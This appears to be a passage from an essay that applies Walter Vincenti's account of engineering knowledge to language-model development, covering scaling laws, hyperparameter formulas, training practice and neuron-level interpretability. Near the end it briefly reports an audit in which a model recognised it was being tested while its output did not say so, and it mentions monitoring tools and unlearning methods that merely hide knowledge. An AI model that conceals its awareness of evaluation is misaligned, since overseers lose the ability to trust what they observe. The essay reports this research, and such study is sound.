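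So parameter variation still needs some theory. Durand and Lesley had no adequate theory of how air flows around a blade, but engineers needed enough theory to know that J was the right ratio to compare. Relying on J also limits the results. If the blade tips approach the speed of sound, the air behaves differently, and two propellers with the same J may perform very differently. Model tests can mislead in other ways too, and Stanford Libraries' *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* lists a 1926 report in which Durand and Lesley compared their models with similar propellers in flight. Machine-learning researchers use a method much like parameter variation when they fit scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or computation.

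### Practical considerations

Making and using devices teaches engineers many things that aren't in theories or tables. They learn what a factory can make, how mechanics will repair the product, and rules of thumb about what usually works. They learn most of this on the job and often couldn't write it all down.

Flush riveting is the best example. The drag of a rivet head increases roughly with the square of the speed, so as aluminium aeroplanes got faster in the 1930s, domed heads became a serious nuisance. The right way to make the recess for each flush rivet depended on how thick the skin was and what the workers and their tools could do, so a designer couldn't just specify flush rivets and leave the rest to the factory. Problems in the factory led to design changes, which then had to go back to the factory.

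Some of the necessary knowledge was never written down, such as the feel riveters developed for how much pressure to apply. Vincenti called such knowledge tacit, and distinguished it from descriptive knowledge of how things are and prescriptive knowledge of how to do something.

### Design instrumentalities

Design instrumentalities are the procedures, ways of thinking and skills of judgement that engineers use to carry out a design. Examples include dividing an aeroplane into wing, fuselage and landing gear so that different teams can work on them, reasoning by analogy, and picturing how parts will move. Parameter variation is another example. The propeller efficiencies that Durand and Lesley measured are data, but knowing how to plan such a series of tests is a design instrumentality that engineers could also use on other devices.

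It's the vaguest of the six. Stacey and colleagues quote Vincenti's admission that he included it "more for the sake of balance" than to cover the subject completely.

### How engineers gain this knowledge

Vincenti also listed seven activities that produce engineering knowledge. His cases contain examples of all of them:

- **Transfer from science:** engineers took Newton's laws from physics and built control-volume analysis on them.
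- **Invention:** Davis came up with a new wing section.
- **Theoretical engineering research:** Prandtl and his students turned scattered calculations into a systematic method.
- **Experimental engineering research:** Durand and Lesley tested their propellers.
- **Design practice:** Warner wrote his requirements for flying qualities while advising on the design of the DC-4.
- **Production:** aircraft makers learned how to rivet thin skins by doing it.
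- **Direct trial:** pilots flew finished aeroplanes and reported what they were like.

Most activities can produce several kinds of knowledge. For instance, a test flight may give engineers a measurement or show them that they had the wrong criterion.

Vincenti explained how the knowledge grows with a phrase from the psychologist Donald Campbell, "blind variation and selective retention". Engineers think of possible designs, try them and keep the ones that work. In a 1997 interview with the magazine *Invention & Technology*, Vincenti said that engineers can't foresee the outcome when they try something really new, but that their choices aren't random, because they rule out many ideas in their heads before they test anything. He compared them to a blind person in an unfamiliar alley, who explores deliberately with a cane without knowing where the alley leads.

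Trying every idea at full size would be slow, expensive and sometimes fatal, so engineers do calculations or test models instead. Vincenti called these substitutes vicarious trials, and used them to explain why the Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane before the French, who had started experimenting at about the same time. The Wrights could reject many bad designs through analysis and wind-tunnel tests, while the French pioneers made little use of theory, so they mostly had to build a machine and try to fly it.

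A substitute is only useful if it resembles the real thing in the ways that matter. Davis's wing did well in the tunnel because the models were smooth, and Puckett's wing did well on paper because the theory left out friction. Vincenti called this uncertainty "unsureness" and thought it decreased as tests and calculations became more precise. He was less hopeful about blindness. Engineers in a mature field know much more than the pioneers did, but the easy improvements are gone, and it may be just as hard to see where the next improvement will come from.

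But more precise tests don't always help. The engineers at Kasper Instruments measured Canon's aligner by the standards of their own older machine, and they wouldn't have discovered that these were the wrong standards by measuring more precisely. With a familiar design, engineers have usually had time to find out which tests predict success. A radically new design may need different tests, and engineers may have to build and use it to find out which.

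### How far each kind reaches

Some engineering knowledge is about one configuration, some is about a whole class of devices and some is about nature at large. Vincenti's six kinds don't line up neatly with these, because most of them contain both narrow and broad knowledge:

| Kind of knowledge | A narrow example | A broad example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | One configuration: the tail goes behind the wing | A class of devices: a fixed wing holds up an aeroplane as power drives it forward |
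| Criteria and specifications | One configuration: limits on flying qualities for aeroplanes with straight wings and a tail at the rear | A class of devices: a pilot should be able to control any aeroplane without great effort |
| Theoretical tools | One configuration: a formula for how much a rear tail steadies an aeroplane | Nature at large: control-volume analysis |
| Quantitative data | One configuration: the control forces measured on one type of aeroplane | Nature at large: the density of air |
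| Practical considerations | One configuration: the best order for riveting a particular fuselage | A class of devices: how to set flush rivets in thin metal |
| Design instrumentalities | A class of devices: how to plan a series of propeller tests | Nearly any design work: how to vary one dimension at a time |

So we can't tell whether engineers' knowledge will apply to a new design just from knowing that they have "data" or "theory". The density of air stays the same whatever flies through it. But the specifications for flying qualities applied to the standard aeroplane of about 1940, and Jackson notes that engineers even expressed them in terms of that design. An aeroplane with no tail would have needed at least some new specifications. Design concepts, criteria and practical considerations are never purely about nature, because they depend on what people want from a device or how they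 make it.

This also helps with the disagreement over Pitt's claim that engineering knowledge transfers more easily than scientific knowledge. The best evidence for him is probably the Britannia Bridge in Wales, which Vincenti studied with the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg. In the 1840s the railway engineer Robert Stephenson needed to cross the Menai Strait. He thought a suspension bridge would be too flexible for trains, and an arch would have blocked the masts of Royal Navy ships. So he had the trains run inside two iron box beams with unsupported spans of 450 feet. Nobody had built anything like it. He and his colleagues found in tests that the main danger was buckling in the thin plates at the top of the beam, which the load compressed, and they had to learn how to prevent it.

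Engineers built only a few more bridges of this type, which used too much iron and had poor ventilation. But Rosenberg kept finding references to the bridge in writings about cranes and ships, and asked Vincenti what engineers in those fields had learned from it. They had learned how thin-walled structures buckle. This applied to ships because a hull bends like a box beam as it passes over waves. The Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti* adds that the same knowledge was later useful for all-metal aircraft.

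Engineering knowledge can therefore remain useful after the device it came from is no longer used. But the knowledge that carried over here, as with Pitt's stress calculations, was about how materials behave, and scientific knowledge can be just as reusable. Control-volume analysis, which relies on physics, has spread to mechanical, civil and chemical engineering. Engineers also still use Newton's laws more than a century after Einstein. How reusable knowledge is seems to depend much more on its subject than on whether a scientist or an engineer discovered it.

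Knowledge can also stop being useful while remaining true. Polanyi noticed this about what he called systematic technology, research that people carry out like pure science but only because it concerns a useful device. He thought the research would "lose all interest" if people gave up the device. An expert on the valves of piston engines knew just as much after the jet engine arrived, but most of that knowledge didn't apply to the new engine.

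### What the scheme leaves out

Stacey and colleagues find no place in Vincenti's list for methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the ways a product could fail and estimate how likely and how serious each one is. They accept that a method may use theoretical tools, but argue that the instructions for using them are not theoretical tools themselves. Methods also differ from practical considerations, which are mostly about what a design should be like rather than how to work. The procedures that Vincenti mentions under design instrumentalities are very general problem-solving strategies, unlike the detailed methods that engineers now learn and that regulators in some industries require.

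One could reply that "procedures" covers methods and that Vincenti said too little about them. Schmidt replies this way to two other critics, Diane Bailey and Julie Gainsburg of Stanford. They studied three small structural engineering firms near San Francisco and added four categories to Vincenti's six: choosing suitable structural parts, judging how easy a building is to construct, organising the work, and "engineering politics", which means dealing with clients, architects and contractors. Schmidt thinks all four fit into the original scheme. He is probably right, but only because design instrumentalities is such a loose category that almost anything about how engineers work will fit.

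Whether or not methods deserve their own category, people can easily apply them outside the conditions that made them work. Six Sigma began as a way to reduce variation in manufacturing, where engineers can measure how far each part departs from its intended size. Companies later applied it to product development, including things that are hard to measure, such as communication. One of Stacey's co-authors saw a company measure the distances between desks to work out who might be talking to whom. The company claimed to have learned something useful, and perhaps it had, but Six Sigma's success in factories was little evidence either way.

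The German philosopher Günter Ropohl proposed another addition, sociotechnical knowledge, which concerns how devices, people and institutions affect each other. Stacey and colleagues agree that Vincenti's list lacks it. Vincenti did consider people, since the work on flying qualities depended on pilots' opinions, but engineers used those opinions to write a specification. He says much less about how a new aeroplane affects an airline or a city, and an engineer could know everything on his list and still judge those effects poorly.

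Finally, all five cases come from American aeronautics, and Vincenti admitted that his background had biased his account. It is some reassurance that Bailey and Gainsburg could apply most of his categories to engineers who design buildings. They also found that more than 70% of the knowledge these engineers used came from practice, and the rest from the established knowledge of the profession. They studied only three small firms, which is too few to establish that figure for engineers in general. The figure also doesn't mean that formal education matters little, since Bailey and Gainsburg describe established knowledge as a requirement for entering the job. But Vincenti, Bailey and Gainsburg all studied fields in which engineers had agreed for decades on what they were building.

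## Measured data, working rules and theory in machine learning

The engineers Vincenti studied knew roughly what an aeroplane would look like before they started on the details. Most people who build language models are now in a similar position. A new model is nearly always a transformer or a close relative, and its makers mainly decide how large to make it, how to keep it cheap to run and what to train it on.

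### The normal configuration of a language model

A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of similar layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's list separately. The layer adds these results to the list it received, and a rescaling step called normalisation keeps the numbers in a manageable range. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

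Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who draws diagrams of published models, finds the leading open models of 2024 and 2025 structurally similar to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The largest recent change is that most big models now use a "mixture of experts", in which each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Other companies have copied its layout almost exactly, changing mainly the experts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has more of them than DeepSeek V3, and Mistral Large 3 has half as many as DeepSeek V3, each twice as large.

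Attention varies more. It runs several times in parallel within a layer, in units called heads, and the model has to store data about every earlier token for the heads to use. Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counts the designs of 138 published models. A model can appear in more than one row here:

| Design | How it works | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Original multi-head attention | Each head has its own stored data | 4 |
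| Grouped-query attention and relatives | Several heads share stored data | 96 |
| Latent attention and relatives | The model compresses the stored data | 36 |
| Local and global layers | Some layers look only at nearby tokens | 46 |
| Hybrids | Some layers replace attention with a running summary of the text | 31 |
| No attention | Every layer uses a running summary | 1 |

Nearly all these variations are ways to save memory and computation on long texts. Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that agents and models that reason at length keep far more text in use than earlier chatbots did, so storing it has become a main constraint. This is normal design in Vincenti's sense, because it aims to make a known device more efficient.

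Some recent models change how the layers connect. DeepSeek V4 carries four parallel streams of information from layer to layer, where earlier models had one. GLM-5.4, a Chinese model listed in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* in November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. Henderson and Clark would call these architectural changes, since the components stay largely the same. The engineers didn't treat the change in DeepSeek V4 as routine. They first tried the parallel streams on an experimental model with 27 billion parameters, where training took 6.7% longer.

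These counts leave out the most important models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the designs of their strongest systems. xAI released Grok 2.5 after using it as its main product, and Raschka found the design fairly standard. But one older model is weak evidence about the unpublished ones. He also counts several models from the same family separately.

A model's layout explains only part of how well it performs. Google's Gemma 4 looks almost the same as Gemma 3 in Raschka's diagrams but does far better on tests. In *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka notes that the diagrams omit many details of training, which probably account for much of the improvement.

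### Scaling laws as parameter variation

The largest body of measured data in machine learning is on how performance changes with size. Practitioners collect it much as Durand and Lesley collected propeller data. They train many small models, varying the model size or the amount of training text step by step, then measure the loss of each and fit a formula to the results.

The best-known formula comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it to more than 400 models and used the study to plan a larger one called Chinchilla:

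L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited text. The fitted numbers A and B set the size of these extra losses, and a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

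A computer finds the five numbers by searching for values that bring the predicted losses as close as possible to the measured ones. A search can get stuck on a poor answer, so the original procedure repeats the search from 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

DeepMind published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, so the formula gives

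L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.94

At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. The calculation extrapolates well beyond the data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a reconstruction of the DeepMind runs in which the largest model had about 16 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as Chinchilla.

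The published fit was also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt the data from DeepMind's graphs and found that the original search for the best fit had stopped too early. Rounding the published numbers added further bias. DeepMind reported margins of error so narrow that it would have needed over 600,000 experiments to justify them. The corrected values are roughly E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, only 2% above the original prediction.

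But practitioners mainly use the formula to decide what to build, and there the error matters much more. For the amount of computation used to train Chinchilla, the formula with the original values predicts the lowest loss for a model with about 32 billion parameters and 93 tokens of text per parameter. With the corrected values, the best model has about 73 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, which is close to what DeepMind built. DeepMind had also estimated the best size in two other ways, and these supported the larger model. The two sets of predictions also diverge with scale. For a model with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and 100 times its text, the original values give a loss of 1.75 and the corrected values give 1.85.

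An earlier mistake was more expensive. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had concluded from their own scaling laws that, as budgets grew, most of the extra computation should go into larger models and not into more text. Companies then built very large models with too little training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher at one or two tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20. The right ratio stays roughly constant because, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives, it is proportional to

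C^((a − b)/(a + b))

where C is the amount of computation, and a and b are nearly equal. Later researchers traced the 2020 result to details such as how to count parameters and how to adjust the step size at the start of training. So practitioners misjudged the best size for their own kind of model for about two years, with a large body of data in front of them.

The fitted numbers also depend heavily on which models go into the fit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a value for A of about 4.3 million from one set of training runs on Wikipedia text and 239 from another. This can happen when all the models have the same number of tokens per parameter, because model size and the amount of text then rise together and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*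 (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse the further a model's computation lies beyond the fitted range. Unlike the density of air, these numbers describe only one kind of model, trained in one way on one kind of text.

### Formulas for training settings

Practitioners also use this method to choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training. Two of the most important are the step size η, usually called the learning rate, and the batch size, the amount of text the computer processes before each adjustment. Training can fail altogether if the step size is too large, and it wastes computation if the step size is too small.

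Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models with different settings, using nearly a million hours of processor time and about 100 trillion tokens. They fitted two formulas for the best settings:

η = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

The researchers tested the formulas on a case they had left out of the fit, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The formulas give a step size of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens for this model. The researchers trained 120 copies with different settings, and the formulas' choice came within 0.1% of the lowest loss. Older formulas' choices gave losses between 0.4% and 1% above the lowest.

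These small differences matter because, by the corrected Chinchilla formula, a team would need roughly twice the computation to lower Chinchilla's loss by 1%.

The formulas also worked for models with different numbers and widths of layers, for mixtures of experts, and for training text that was more than half computer code. But all of these models were transformers, and the test model had less than a thousandth as many parameters as today's biggest models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has derived the formulas from first principles.

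Their sweep would take more computation than most groups have. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) describes a way to find such formulas with less than a tenth of the usual computation. The method always chooses the experiment that should reduce the uncertainty most for the computation it uses.

Small experiments can mislead, however, if researchers try too few settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 8% of the combinations came close to the best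 result, compared with 28% at 134 million. Other researchers had concluded that scaling laws break down in small models, but they may just not have tuned those models enough.

### Predicting results before training ends

Scaling laws are more convincing when practitioners use them to predict a result they haven't seen. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, as the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes. Soon after training began, the company very accurately predicted the final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of these predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

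The prediction was a real achievement, since a thousandfold extrapolation leaves plenty of room for error. But the evidence is one company's account of one model, so it can't show how often such predictions fail.

Programming problems may also be unusually predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of language models on 46 tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others it rose suddenly, fell, moved up and down, or showed no clear pattern.

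The results also depended on how researchers ran the tests. One team's models got better and then worse on a set of common-sense questions, while another team's models improved steadily on the same set. Measuring the loss on a different collection of text could also reverse which of two training sets came out better.

Some of this irregularity may come from the measurements. On one task, performance showed no pattern among models with very similar losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better techniques might make such predictions reliable, as they did for predictions about training itself. Other researchers have found that models with the same training text and the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody can predict those abilities. Still, people who want to know what a future model will do care about its abilities, and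 practitioners predict these much less well than they predict loss. Whether the tests measure the right abilities is a separate problem.

Reinforcement learning needs a different formula, because practitioners usually track the share of problems that the model solves, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve. With their symbols slightly changed, it is

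R = R_start + (R_max − R_start)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

where R is the share solved, C is the computation so far, R_start is the share solved at the outset and R_max is the ceiling. At C_mid the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 2, which is close to what they found for their best method, the model has made 80% of the gain by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid.

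Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, fitted a curve to the results from the first 50,000 processor-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. Some methods that do well early on level off at lower performance than others, and a team can now use such a curve to find this out without completing the whole run.

However, they only doubled the computation, a far easier test than OpenAI's. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve gives little evidence about other kinds of work.

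Their experiments also show how much the effect of a change can depend on the rest of the design. Using more precise numbers in the last part of the calculation raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 for one training method, but made hardly any difference in the final recipe for the same model. The researchers kept the change anyway because it helped a larger model.

### Logs, playbooks and rules of thumb

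Much of what it takes to train a large model isn't in any formula. When researchers at Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, they kept a logbook and published it in 2022. Hardware failures forced them to restart training by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When the loss suddenly shot up, they found that they could usually rescue the run by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the step size.

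This is close to what Vincenti called practical considerations. Like the riveters' knowledge of how hard to press, it comes from doing the job. The Meta team wrote it down, which was unusual. Google researchers published their *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* in 2023 partly because practitioners rarely documented the recipes they used. More specialised guides have followed, such as the *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), which covers how much computation to spend on generating trial answers in reinforcement learning.

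Practitioners often know that something works without being sure why. Some mixture-of-experts models have a "shared expert" that processes every token. DeepSeek V3 has one, but Alibaba's Qwen team dropped it from Qwen3. When Raschka wondered why, Junyang Lin, one of the developers, replied that they hadn't seen a significant enough improvement from it and had worried about how efficiently the model would run with it. He added, "No straight answer to this question honestly." The team's next design, Qwen3-Next, had a shared expert again.

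Published evidence often can't settle such questions. The Allen Institute for AI moved the normalisation step in its OLMo 2 model and also added a new one inside attention. Training became more stable, but the published comparison tested both changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. Durand and Lesley would have varied them separately. But large training runs are expensive, and a company that has found a stable combination has little reason to pay for more runs to test worse ones.

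Practitioners also change their minds about larger parts of the design. The Chinese company MiniMax replaced most of the attention in its M1 model with a substitute that needs less computation, then went back to ordinary attention in M2. The substitute had worked with simple prompts but did badly at reasoning and in long conversations. Moonshot AI soon tried a similar substitute in a fairly small model, and later used it in most layers of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The problems MiniMax found were evidently specific to its version of the idea.

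### How much theory practitioners have

Theory gives practitioners some direct help in choosing the step size. Suppose a unit in a network adds up *n* weighted inputs. A training step changes all *n* weights, and the changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so their combined effect grows with *n*. For a wider network's output to change by the same amount, the change in each weight should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. A practitioner can therefore find the best step size for a narrow network and use it to calculate the right one for a wide network, as long as the initial weights follow a matching rule.

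Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed this idea into a full method, known as μP, in 2022. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training.

This is a different kind of knowledge from a fitted formula, because the argument explains why the step size has to change and should hold for widths nobody has tried. However, Li and colleagues point out that μP requires changes to a model's initial weights and its attention. It also covers less than a fitted formula, with no guidance on batch size or on how to adjust the step size for a different kind or amount of text. Practitioners still have to find those settings by measurement.

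*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a general theory is taking shape and will be a "mechanics" of how networks learn. Part of the evidence is that mathematicians can fully describe training in some simplified cases, such as a network whose layers only multiply and add. More comes from imaginary networks of infinite width or depth, which are easier to analyse than real ones and sometimes behave similarly.

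Engineers have often got good results from idealised theories, so the gap between these networks and real ones isn't a decisive objection. But Puckett's wing shows that the effects a theory omits can matter more than the ones it includes. A network that only multiplies and adds can't represent most of the functions that make real networks useful. Practitioners still find the numbers in their scaling laws by training models, and the claim that a full theory will arrive is another forecast by people in the field.

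### Judgement, and models that do design work

Practitioners also have to decide which experiments are worth running. Vincenti counted this kind of judgement among the design instrumentalities, and it is hard to measure. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure it for AI safety research in *TASTE*. They asked experienced researchers to compare proposed experiments, let them discuss disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs of proposals. *TASTE* estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the final labels on 77% of the pairs. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%.

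Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, luck could easily shift a score by 5 percentage points. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near 50% and one scored below it. So current models seem to have little of this kind of judgement, or at least little that the test can detect. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model couldn't search the web, so neither gave a considered opinion.

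The human score shows that experienced researchers share some sense of what makes a good experiment. But they would still disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, even though Baig and colleagues removed the pairs that people felt unsure about. The test measures only whether people agree. Nobody has run all the proposed experiments to see whether the preferred ones taught researchers more.

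Models do a growing share of the design work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate is uncertain because it relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the trend is real, it may change what human practitioners know. Someone who supervises many automated experiments sees more results but gets less of the hands-on practice that taught earlier engineers things they couldn't fully write down.

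## What practitioners do not know about how models work or how to specify them

A company can skilfully choose a model's size, settings and training text without knowing how the finished model produces its answers. In normal design, as Vincenti described it, engineers know the operational principle, or how the device works, before they start. Machine-learning practitioners have that knowledge of the training process, which people designed part by part, but not of the trained model, whose inner workings nobody designed.

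### The training process

By Polanyi's definition, someone who knows a machine's operational principle can say what each part does and why it connects to the others. Practitioners can do this for training. The architecture provides an adjustable function, the text provides examples, the loss measures the errors, and the slope of the loss determines which way each parameter moves. If any of these parts is missing, training fails, and practitioners can explain why. Without a loss, for example, there is no slope to follow.

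Developers can't fully justify some parts of their designs, such as the shared expert. There is also still no complete theory of why trained models do so well on text that wasn't in their training data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned nearly all the labels. A network can evidently lower its loss by memorisation alone, so the fact that training lowers loss doesn't explain why networks trained on real data usually do more than memorise.

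But engineers can know an operational principle without a complete theory. Consolidated's engineers knew how a wing holds up an aeroplane, though they couldn't explain why Davis's wing section performed so well in the wind tunnel. Practitioners know the operational principle of training in the same sense.

### The trained model

Anyone who has a model's weights can write out every multiplication and addition that leads to an answer. But Polanyi argued that the physics of a clock doesn't explain what its parts are for, and the same is true of a model's arithmetic. Someone can calculate that changing one weight from 0.13 to 0.12 makes a certain answer slightly less probable without knowing what function the weight served.

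Practitioners know what some parts of a model are for, because people designed its architecture. Designers included attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. But they didn't decide which information a particular attention head would bring in, or what later layers would do with it. Training determined those details when it set the weights.

A thing can have an operational principle even if nobody designed it. Nobody designed the heart, but William Harvey explained in 1628 how it pumps blood around the body, and Polanyi himself applied the concept of an operational principle to living organs. Every part of a model is there because it helped to lower the loss, in roughly the sense that we have hearts because they helped our ancestors survive, but neither fact explains what the part or the heart does. If a trained model has an operational principle, researchers have to discover it,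 and how much they have discovered so far is an empirical question.

### Reading single neurons

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained models. Neurons, the single units of the feed-forward networks, are an obvious place to start. Each neuron produces one number, its activation, for each token. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, researchers could list what each one responds to.

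For years, trying to understand models by studying their neurons looked hopeless. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 an OpenAI project found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Many researchers stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model to separate the concepts.

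Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves seem to have one main function, another 7% seem to have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

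Many of the seemingly arbitrary mixtures of inputs that neurons respond to can be explained by how they developed. One neuron at first responded only to the letter pair "iy". It later began responding to the abbreviation "diy" as well, and then to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that letter pair. Someone who saw only the final neuron might well have called these responses unrelated.

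Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire have run more precise tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts of a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but by the corrected Chinchilla formula, training a model like Chinchilla with about a sixth of the computation would raise its loss by a similar amount.

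AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which worsened the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with guesses based on the description. The guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Some neurons still mixed unrelated concepts.

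In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

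### From parts to a working whole

Polanyi's definition also requires the reasons why the parts connect as they do, and researchers know much less about these. A model usually uses many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

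Even if researchers could describe all those neurons correctly, a list of 286,000 descriptions wouldn't explain why the model chose a particular word. Henderson and Clark's distinction between knowledge of components and knowledge of how they work together applies here too. Shone and Dunlap have begun to connect the two for simple facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. However, recalling facts is a fairly small part of what models do, and this work is still far from explaining how a model plans a large program.

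Practitioners can also change the behaviour they measure in a model without knowing what they have changed inside it. For example, some training methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge so that the model can't pass it on. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead, and studying neurons helped to show how.

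Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into components and explain how these produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proven difficult, and that the team now concentrates on safety work that should be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team changed its focus partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output.

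Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a translator from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes a list of activations in words, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Both copies are rewarded for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

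During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. The researchers checked their findings with other methods because nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

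A translation of this kind can help people notice a problem, but it only describes what the model represents at one moment. It doesn't explain the mechanism that produces that representation.

Researchers can now describe many parts of a trained model and trace some of the paths between them, so it's no longer accurate to say that nobody knows what goes on inside one. Jackson explained step by step how the parts of a pendulum clock together produce the result, and researchers still can't do that for a whole model.

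It is also unclear how widely their findings apply. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's methods work on those companies' unpublished designs. Cammarata's experiments suggest that architecture matters a great deal. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If improvements made for other reasons can make models easier to interpret, a later change could also make them harder to interpret.

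### Turning "helpful" and "safe" into requirements

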